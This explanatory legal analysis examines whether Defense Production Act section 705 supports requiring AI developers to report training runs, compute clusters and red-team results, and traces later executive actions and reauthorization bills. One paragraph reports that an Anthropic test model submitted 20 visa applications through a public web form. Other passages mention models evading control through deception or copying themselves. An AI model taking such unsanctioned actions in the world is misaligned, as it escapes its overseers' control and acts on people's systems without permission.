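# The legal debate over using the Defense Production Act to require reports on AI training runs

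## What the government required of AI developers, and under which law

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the companies that build the largest AI models to report to the US Department of Commerce on their training runs (the long computations in which models learn from data), safety tests and computing clusters. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that lets the president direct, fund and survey private industry for national defense. Lawyers, think tanks and politicians have disagreed ever since over whether section 705 of the Act, which lets the president gather information, authorizes this requirement.

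President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but in 2026 officials again looked to the Defense Production Act for power over AI companies.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Act with seven titles and let four of them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four had let the president requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), describes the three titles that remain:

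- Title I lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also covers the allocation of scarce materials.
- Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand the supply of critical goods.
- Title VII holds the general provisions. They include the definition of "national defense", a power to make voluntary agreements with industry, and section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), under which the president may demand information and reports in order to administer the Act.

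Biden's reporting requirement rested on Title VII and did not force companies to take government contracts or pay them anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for carrying it out. BIS already used section 705 for industrial base assessments, which are surveys of an industry's capacity to support the national defense. According to BIS in the Federal Register (2024), most of these surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research.

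Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections with no expiry date, and section 705 is not one of them. A House committee voted 41-0 in April 2026 for a bill that would move the expiry date to 2031, but the Senate still had no companion bill in mid-August. On 8 October 2026, a week after the expiry date, the Department of Energy announced plans to spend up to $150 million under Title III (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The administration evidently still treated the Act as in force, but this is only indirect evidence about section 705. If that section has lapsed, the government could not base a new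 reporting order on it until Congress revived it.

### What section 4.2 required

The reporting requirement was in section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. He cited the Defense Production Act and said the purpose was to ensure and verify a steady supply of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense and protecting critical infrastructure.

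The first requirement applied to companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful across many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

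These companies had to give the government three kinds of information, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned work on training such models, including the physical and digital security around the training process;
- who owns and who holds the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine what a model does), and how the company protects them from theft;
- the results of red-team testing, meaning deliberate attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws in a model, together with whatever the company had done in response.

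For the third item, Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to write testing guidance. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, affect online or physical events by operating software and other tools, or copy or spread itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to hand over. The section did not give the Commerce Department power to approve or stop a model.

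The second duty required less information but applied to more parties, including those that were not training a model. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power.

Section 4.2 also contained a plan to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. Biden based that plan on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the argument over section 705 does not apply to it.

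A definition based on what a model can do is hard to apply before the model exists, so Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and keep them up to date. He also set interim thresholds. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps on a computer), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

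### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported the new requirement in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, adding that the administration was also looking at legislation in Congress.

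Biden had asked for information on an ongoing basis, but a survey happens only once. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent and invited comments until 11 October. The bureau reasoned that the defense industry would come to depend on such models. It proposed adding the new text to its existing regulations on industrial base surveys.

Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or if it planned to do either in the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing, and seven days to respond to any follow-up. After filing once, a company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for each of the next seven quarters,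 so a single large training run would lead to about two years of reporting to BIS.

The proposal went further than the order in two places. The order required companies to report on models, whereas BIS proposed to cover any "U.S. person", which included citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the country, as well as American organizations and their foreign branches. BIS also added a fourth topic to its questions, covering other information on the safety and reliability of models, or on activities or risks of concern to national security. The Federal Register notice lists this topic among those that section 4.2 of the order mandates, but the order contains only three.

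### How large the thresholds are

BIS kept the two headline numbers from the order and changed some of the conditions around them.

| | Executive Order 14110, interim | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same figure, but left to a separate survey |
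| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster's networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | A single data center | No such condition |

Sparsity is a chip feature that raises the advertised peak speed by skipping multiplications by zero. Excluding it from the speed calculation would have exempted some clusters, as would tripling the network-speed threshold. Dropping the single-site condition would have had the opposite effect, because a company could no longer stay below the threshold by spreading linked machines over several buildings. Counting operations per training run instead of per model may also have narrowed the requirement. On a literal reading, a developer that built one model through several separate runs, each below 10^26 operations but together above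 it, would have met the order's test but not the rule's.

The two main thresholds fit together. A cluster at exactly the reporting line needs

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days, to complete a training run at exactly the reporting line. That assumes the theoretical peak, which no real cluster sustains. At 40% utilization the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The owner of one such cluster could therefore finish three reportable runs between one quarterly notice and the next, which helps explain why BIS wanted to hear about plans as well as completed work. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. The same cluster would pass it in about 17 minutes at peak, or 42 minutes at 40%.

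When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It also noted that 10^26 operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed. Neither statement is reliable now. BIS expected the number of covered persons to grow as the technology advanced, though it said the Secretary could limit the number by updating the thresholds. It is uncertain how many runs exceeded the threshold for training in 2025 and 2026. The rule would have produced an official count every quarter. Without it, developers decide whether to disclose how much computing power they used to train a model.

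### Revocation, and what replaced the requirement

Trump revoked the requirement on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). BIS had only proposed a rule by then, and a proposed rule is not binding. BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, so it may still be formally pending, but the order it was meant to carry out is no longer in force.

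BIS cited three sources of authority for its proposal: the Act, Biden's AI order, and Executive Order 13603 of 2012, through which the president delegates powers under the Act to government departments. Only the AI order was revoked in January 2025. As long as section 705 remains in force, a later administration could direct BIS to send out another survey without the president first having to delegate the power again.

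For most of the next year and a half, the Trump administration took a deregulatory approach to AI. It partly departed from this approach on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump told several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

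Trump's arrangement is less similar to Biden's than PPC Land suggested when it described the two as closely matched. Biden compelled companies to supply information about training, security and tests while the work was under way, whereas Trump invited them to lend the government a nearly finished model. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reported on the day of signing that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. The order does not mention the Defense Production Act.

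Under Section 3(c) of the June order, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A duty to file reports is none of these, so the disclaimer does not rule one out. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, went further and called the result a de facto licensing system. That claim is hard for outsiders to judge because, by Conner's account, the administration had still not released the framework in mid-October.

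In late September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the measures were announced.

Less than two weeks later the government did announce a reporting duty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling all AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relayed the task force's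 position that this is a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, and Aydogan's account mentions no statute behind it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI developers. The duty covers only security incidents, so a company that trains a very large model without one has nothing to report.

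The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

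A bipartisan Senate bill would have the secretary of defense write reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

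## Does the power to gather information cover standing reports?

Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, that the order rested mainly on section 705. The best clue is that the order told companies to provide "information, reports, or records", and section 705 lets the president obtain information and require reports and record-keeping. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, also said in January 2024 that her department was using the Act to survey companies that train large models, and section 705 is the power the department normally uses for surveys.

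The order's legality therefore depends largely on the scope of section 705, particularly whether it allows the government to require reports indefinitely.

### The text of section 705

Congress wrote section 705 in 1950 and has amended it several times. The current text, in the U.S. Code under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may ask for reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Section 4.2 of Biden's order used only the milder power to ask for reports.

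The power applies to "any person", not only to defense contractors or companies that have taken money under the Act, so it covers an AI developer that has never sold anything to the Pentagon. It also covers individuals, which helps BIS defend its proposal to include every "U.S. person".

The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to a stated purpose. Because of the "or", the government does not have to show that the information is necessary. The phrase "in his discretion" makes the president the first judge of what is appropriate, though a court may still have to decide how much to defer to that judgment.

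The Act allows the government to gather information for "the enforcement or the administration of" the Act and of regulations or orders issued under it. This purpose is the main limit on what the government may ask about, and much of the legal dispute is about how to read it. On a narrow reading, the government may collect only what it needs to use its other powers under the Act, such as which factories could fill a priority order, while on a broad reading it may collect anything relevant to the national defense goals that the Act serves. A president could also issue an order under the Act that requires reports, then say the reports are necessary to enforce that order. This argument is a weak basis for the requirement because it is circular and would leave the limit with no effect.

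Congress made the narrow reading harder to defend in 2003. It added a sentence stating that the power "includes" obtaining information for industry studies that assess whether the US industrial base can support the national defense. Since then, the government has not needed to link such a study to a particular contract or subsidy. The 2003 addition gives defenders of the reporting requirement their best textual argument, provided that the reports count as part of an industry study.

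Section 705 also requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS could probably have met the first condition for most of its questions, since the order listed the topics. But BIS added a much less defined topic, covering other safety and national security matters.

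The condition about existing data may matter more now than it did in 2023. Ball and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Kicking the Tires* that the leading developers already voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test their models. Before demanding test results under section 705, officials would have to consider whether the center's data were adequate. Those data are unlikely to be a full substitute for the reports, because tests on a finished model reveal little about planned training runs or how a company protects its model weights.

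Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but the prison term is a threat to its executives. The government can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. A neighboring section of the Act lets the president seek an injunction against any violation.

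If a company asks for confidential treatment of the information it reports, the government may not publish or disclose that information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to report. The rule does not specify whether passing a report to another agency counts as disclosure. Congress added a paragraph in 1953 that barred such sharing for the records of one agency, the Office of Price Stabilization, but deleted it in 1992. A developer that reports to BIS on its security measures therefore cannot tell from the text alone which other agencies might see the report.

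### Whether the power depends on an emergency

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups questioned the order's legality soon after Biden issued it. They argued, among other things, that AI does not present a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues called this legally dubious, because section 705 does not require a national emergency. They thought it might require, at most, that the information be relevant to the national defense as the Act defines it.

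The rest of the Act supports the view that section 705 applies without a national emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service, Title III mentions national emergencies in several places. For example, the president can skip certain notices to Congress about loans and loan guarantees during an emergency that the president or Congress has declared. Congress evidently knew how to make a power depend on an emergency but did not do so in section 705.

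The critics' best historical support is a statement President George H. W. Bush made in October 1992, when he signed amendments to the Act. Bush objected to using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial base data from American companies, saying this would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Bullock and colleagues, who generally think the order's critics are wrong on the law, took the statement as a sign that Biden's peacetime use of the power was unusual and raised concerns about executive overreach. They also wrote that the statement is not legally binding in any sense.

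Bush's remark deserves even less weight than they gave it. A president's remarks on signing a bill are poor evidence of what Congress meant, and Bush was describing how the power ought to be used more than how far it extends. The law he signed also raised the maximum fine for refusing to comply from $1,000 to $10,000. Most importantly, Bush objected to peacetime collection of industrial base data in 1992, and Congress's 2003 amendment expressly authorized industrial base studies without limiting them to wartime. The remark is still evidence that discomfort with this power is neither new nor specific to AI.

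### One-off surveys and standing reports

The objection to the form of the reports is more serious. Past industrial base surveys described an industry at a particular time, whereas Biden wanted reports on an "ongoing basis". Even Bullock and colleagues conceded that this was unusual, and described the result as closer to a semipermanent institution for gathering information.

Two earlier Commerce Department studies are good precedents for collecting information about the AI industry, but poor ones for requiring continuing reports. In August 1994 the department published a study of the US artificial intelligence sector, and in February 2022 it completed one of the supply chains behind the US information and communications technology industry. These studies show that the government has treated AI as part of the industrial base for three decades and has studied commercial technology companies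 as well as arms makers. But each study ended with a report, and the department published no other assessment of the AI sector in the roughly 30 years between the 1994 study and Biden's order, so it was far from monitoring the sector continuously.

BIS responded by treating the reports as an ongoing assessment and adding them to its survey regulations. The practical argument for this is that a survey of AI developers can be out of date within months, whereas a survey of shipyards may stay useful for years. Without standing reports, the government would have to repeat the AI survey often or work from old data.

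The statute contains support for both sides. Three features favor BIS:

- The president may act "by regulation", and regulations normally set standing rules.
- The president may require "the keeping of such records", which is a continuing duty by nature.
- Congress set no limit on how often the government may ask, so BIS could probably send a fresh survey every quarter. It would be odd if a single rule with the same effect were unlawful.

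The conditions on the power, however, refer to "the investigation, inspection, or inquiry to be made", which sounds like a single exercise with a defined scope. The 2003 sentence refers to "studies", and a study usually ends in findings. If BIS collected reports every quarter and never used them to assess anything, it would be hard to call the program an industry study.

On balance, the text permits repeated reporting, but only if the reports are used for a real assessment. The mandatory survey that BIS sent in January 2024 was close to established practice and would have been fairly easy to defend. The proposed rule was harder to defend, but BIS could have strengthened it by committing to publish or deliver a periodic assessment and by setting a date to review whether it still needed the reports.

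### Whether Title VII only supports the rest of the Act

Section 705 is in Title VII, which contains the Act's general provisions. Ball and Frazier argued that the title therefore has a marginal role. They called it a "potpourri" of provisions that help the government administer the Act but do not confer expansive powers. In their view, inquiries under section 705 are usually meant to find weak points in supply chains that affect the country's readiness for war and similar emergencies.

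Two years earlier, Matt Mittelsteadt, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, took a very different view of the same power. In FedScoop's *Chevron's downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws*, he said it was "crystal clear" from the Act's industry assessment provisions that the president can subpoena companies for information related to the defense industrial base. He thought one could easily make that case for Biden's requirement. In the same article, Divyansh Kaushik, who specializes in AI and national security, said the requirement was a part of Biden's order that was open to challenge. The article also mentioned an earlier call by Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm for Congress and the courts to correct Biden's use of the Act.

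Part of the disagreement arises because the writers were discussing different proposals. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier wrote about a plan, then under discussion in the Trump administration, to make developers submit their models for government review. They concluded that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into any of the Act's powers. Mittelsteadt was discussing compelled disclosure of information, so it is possible to agree with both.

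Ball and Frazier's general point about Title VII has some force against the reporting requirement because it fits the words "enforcement or the administration". It would be a strong objection if those words stood alone. But Congress also stated in 2003 that the power includes industry studies, and Ball and Frazier acknowledged that the Commerce Department may use Title VII to assess the industrial base. A general provision can also give the government substantial power. Their argument is better as a warning against stretching section 705 into a licensing or vetting system than as a reason to reject reports.

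Biden's reporting requirements were also broader than the authority Mittelsteadt called clear. The power to ask about the defense industrial base plainly covers a company's computing capacity, ownership and security, but less plainly covers the results of tests on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Whether it covers those results depends on whether they concern industry's capacity to support the national defense, and so on how broadly the Act defines "national defense."

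### Asking for information and demanding the product

On 24 February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act much more forcefully. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he might invoke it unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

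Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished Hegseth's threat from Biden's requirement in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Biden had used the information power in Title VII, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which covers compulsory contracts and allocation. Rozenshtein called the move from one to the other "an enormous escalation".

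Whether a Title I order would be lawful depends on what the Pentagon demanded. An order that puts the government first in line for an existing product is routine. An order to supply Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions is contested, because the government could call that the same product on new terms and Anthropic could call it a product it does not sell. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation power arguably favored the government here. An order to retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions looks much more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government compel.

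Section 705 raises none of these questions. A company that files a report keeps control of its model, its customers and its terms of sale. Doubts about forced retraining are therefore not a reason to doubt the reporting requirement, and a court ruling that upheld the requirement would not establish that the government can commandeer a model. Rozenshtein thought, however, that Biden's use of the Act to require reports makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

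The distinction between information and product could still become unclear. Section 705 also lets the president inspect "property", and a future administration might argue that model weights are property and that running tests on them is an inspection. Biden did not ask for the weights themselves, only for information about them. Ball and Frazier's objection would apply much more directly to an inspection demand than to a questionnaire. Such a demand would also need to serve the same statutory purpose as any other use of section 705.

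### Whether section 705 is still in force

Congress moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 in section 2004 of a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the measure by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September. The Act, including section 705, was therefore still in force when the Department of Energy announced its Title III spending in October.

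The Act's new expiry date is also close. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported on 24 November that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap to fund the government after 11 December. Continued funding would not automatically extend the Act. The September law extended it in a separate provision, and Congress would need to do something similar again.

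If the Act lapses, the effect on section 705 is not entirely clear. The president has the power to gather information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would mean until December 2028. But section 705 would also expire, and it is hard to see how the two-year extension could outlast the section that contains it. The more cautious reading is that the extra two years only let the government finish investigating earlier conduct. Even if the full power lasted those two years, officials would have to explain how a new AI reporting program helps to administer an Act that has mostly stopped operating.

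If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government might still be able to use a separate law. The U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President* gives the president an almost identical power, but the information must help administer certain chapters of military law on the defense industrial base. The government would therefore need a new argument for requiring the reports.

H.R. 7688, the reauthorization bill that a House committee approved in April, would keep section 705 but narrow it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) contains these changes:

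| | Current section 705 | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| General test | "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | "necessary" |
| Industry studies | Information "in order to" perform them | Information "essential to" perform them |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific bar | The president may not use the power to obtain it |

The bill would also renumber the section as 305 and send all lawsuits over actions under the Act to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

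The first two changes matter most for AI. The government could no longer rely on the president's discretion or argue only that the information was appropriate. It would have to show that it needed each item. That would be manageable for questions about computing capacity but difficult for an open-ended question about other safety matters. The bill would not ban standing reports or add an emergency condition to section 705, although it would add one to some uses of Title I. Its ban on collecting sensitive personal information would make little difference to reports on training runs.

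In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received matching text as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, which could give the changes a second way to become law. Until Congress enacts them, the broader 2003 wording applies while section 705 remains in force.

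## Does AI safety reporting serve the national defense as the Act defines it?

Congress defined "national defense" to include much more than the armed forces. The current definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers programs for military and energy production or construction, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". A second sentence adds emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

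Congress built up this definition over six decades. The main steps appear in the code's amendment notes and in Levin (2025), *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee.

| Year | What the definition covered or gained |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other department "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense" |
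| 1953 | Construction, military aid to foreign nations, stockpiling |
| 1970 | Space |
| 1992 | General rewrite, with energy production now in the text |
| 1994 | Emergency preparedness |
| 2003 | Critical infrastructure protection and restoration |
| 2009 | Homeland security, and infrastructure aid to foreign nations |

Several related definitions help the government. Critical infrastructure can be "physical or cyber-based". Homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks and make the country less vulnerable to them. The domestic industrial base includes companies that could reasonably be expected to meet defense needs in peacetime or war, so an AI developer can belong to it without having a defense contract.

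However, the definition covers only certain kinds of "programs" and activities "directly" related to them, whereas the 1950 text also covered departments indirectly concerned with national defense. BIS must therefore show more than that AI generally affects national security.

### BIS's readiness argument

In its proposed rule, BIS treated large AI models as a component that the defense industry would soon depend on. The reasoning in the Federal Register has four steps:

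1. Defense manufacturers will need these models. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI to improve accuracy and maneuverability, makers of satellites and radar use it to filter out noise, and cybersecurity companies use it to detect attacks faster. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve such products further, and foreign competitors to adopt them too.
2. The government must know who can supply them. Information on developers, their plans and their hardware would show whether it should stimulate development or support particular kinds of model.
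3. The government must know whether the models are reliable and secure. An unpredictable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and an enemy could disable or manipulate a vulnerable one.
4. The defense industry must prepare for adversaries who use the models, for example to develop weapons. Red-team results would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures or better safeguards.

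The claim that manufacturers would need the models was partly a prediction. BIS's examples showed that the defense industry used AI, but not that it used the very large general-purpose models the rule covered. The prediction looks more plausible now, because by February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude enough to threaten to use the Act to compel Anthropic.

The argument about adversaries treats the models as a threat rather than a supply. BIS connected the threat to industry by pointing to investments the government might need to make in response. That connection is plausible but less direct, and it depends on the government using the reports to plan those investments.

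BIS also left out some of its best support when it quoted only the first sentence of the definition in its notice, and not the one on emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. Biden's order named critical infrastructure as a purpose of the reporting, and a model that can find and exploit software flaws is obviously relevant to protecting power grids and communication networks.

### The objection that the Act promotes production

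In February 2024, 20 states objected to the order in a letter to Commerce Secretary Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General, who led the group, the states argued that the Act lets the president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise AI development. They complained that the order gave the Commerce Department a "gatekeeping function" (Shaw, 2024, *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech*). They also called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing models and pressing those developers to suit the administration.

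Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, took up the letter at a hearing the following month. "What does this have to do with defense production?" she asked, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified that the order used a law meant to encourage production to curtail innovation.

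Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm objected in a 2024 opinion article, "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". It opens by praising President Clinton's light-touch approach to the early internet, according to Lawfare. Gramm had distrusted the Act since before the AI dispute. After Clinton used it during California's energy crisis, Gramm called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation*.

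Cruz gave broader reasons for opposing AI regulation in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" and accused large companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. Those are reasons for Congress to be careful with new AI laws, but they do not settle what "national defense" means in the Defense Production Act.

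The production objection is weaker than it first appears. The Commerce Department could not block a model, so "gatekeeping" overstates what the requirement did. Reporting could still slow production by taking up a company's time. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate may be low, but even several times that much work would hardly slow a company that can afford a training run large enough to require reporting.

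The Act also does more than promote production. Title VII lets the president block foreign investments that threaten national security, which restricts business far more than a reporting requirement does. The states were right that Congress wrote the Act mainly to secure supply, but that does not mean the government may ask only questions whose answers lead to more output.

### Mehra's case for a narrower Act

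Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, made a fuller argument in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), written for the Mercatus Center. She accepted that section 705 is worded broadly and would give the president significant discretion. But she stressed that the information must help to administer the Act, whose purpose, in her reading, is to make critical goods and services available for national defense.

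Mehra supported this reading with the Act's history. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower used it to expand industry and mining, President Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and President Reagan to support work on rare earth minerals, fiber optics and microelectronics. She argued that these uses met tangible needs, while Biden sought "abstract knowledge" about a technology that was not scarce. She noted that the AI market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after his order.

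Her reading of the Act as a law about tangible supply conflicts with the Act's definitions. "Materials" includes technical information and services that accompany a product, and "industrial resources" includes services and processes. Most of her historical examples also involve the powers to direct or fund production, but the history of section 705 surveys is more relevant. One of those surveys covered the AI sector in 1994.

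The revenue figure does not show that the defense industry has a secure supply of the largest models either. It covers the whole AI market, whereas BIS thought no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. A market can have high revenue and still depend on a few suppliers. In any case, section 705 does not require a shortage, and an industrial survey is one way to find out whether one exists or is likely.

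Mehra's objection to the order's aims is stronger. She quoted passages about discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers, and argued that these harms have no clear connection to national defense, which is true of most of them. However, the passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, which introduced dozens of measures across the government. Section 4.2 had its own stated purpose, which is much closer to the Act because it named national defense and critical infrastructure. But the word "including" before those two terms implies that Biden had other purposes in mind.

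### Meatpacking and infant formula

Mehra compared the AI order with two earlier uses of the Act that she also considered unlawful. In April 2020, Trump designated meat-processing plants as critical infrastructure and directed them to stay open during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022, after contamination closed a large Abbott Nutrition plant, Biden required suppliers of key ingredients to serve infant formula makers before other customers.

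She thought neither shortage was serious enough to affect national defense, because people could buy other foods and many families could use other brands of formula. She considered using the Act to speed up COVID-19 vaccines arguably justified, since no other remedy could do the same job. Her test depends on how serious a shortage is and whether substitutes exist, neither of which appears in the Act's definition. She also understated how serious the formula shortage was for infants who needed a particular product.

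Levin listed infant formula among several recent uses of the Act in "nondefense settings". Others included ventilators and, after the 2017 hurricanes, housing construction and the repair of electrical systems. The statutory definition includes emergency preparedness, so a use can be lawful without being related to the military. Presidents of both parties have read the definition broadly, but that does not prove their reading is correct.

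The National Taxpayers Union argued that AI has a weaker connection to national defense than even infant formula does. It doubted that the most advanced models could help with biological weapons or hacking, and noted that a prize for a model that matched a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad was still unclaimed. Models have since reached that standard and the military now uses them, so AI as a subject is closer to national defense than infant formula is.

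The formula order responded to a shortage by directing supplies to manufacturers, which is what the Act most obviously allows. The AI order dealt with a more military subject, but its purpose was less familiar. Defenders of the reporting requirement can therefore cite the meatpacking and formula orders to support a broad view of national defense, but not to show that safety information serves it.

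### Safety testing and the C-17 study

Bullock and colleagues answered the production objection by arguing that safety testing is as much a part of advanced manufacturing as shaping the parts. They doubted that a court would consider a dangerous new technology's security flaws irrelevant to an Act meant to promote U.S. security. As precedent, they cited a 2018 study of the C-17, a military cargo plane, and said more than 10 pages of it covered suppliers' spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

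That study, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Air Force C-17 Aircraft Supply Chain Impact Assessment* (2018), used section 705 to survey the plane's suppliers after domestic production ended. More than 420 organizations responded. About 15% said they had lost customers because the program ended, and 83% reported no effect. According to the bureau's survey form, *U.S. Air Force C-17 Aircraft Impact Assessment*, the aim was to help officials monitor how a major shutdown affects suppliers and to target assistance.

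The precedent helps BIS because it shows that a section 705 survey need not lead directly to more production, since this one examined the effects of stopping production. It also shows that BIS can ask manufacturers about security. According to its own slides, BIS has also surveyed biomedical firms about cybersecurity, so such questions are not limited to aircraft makers.

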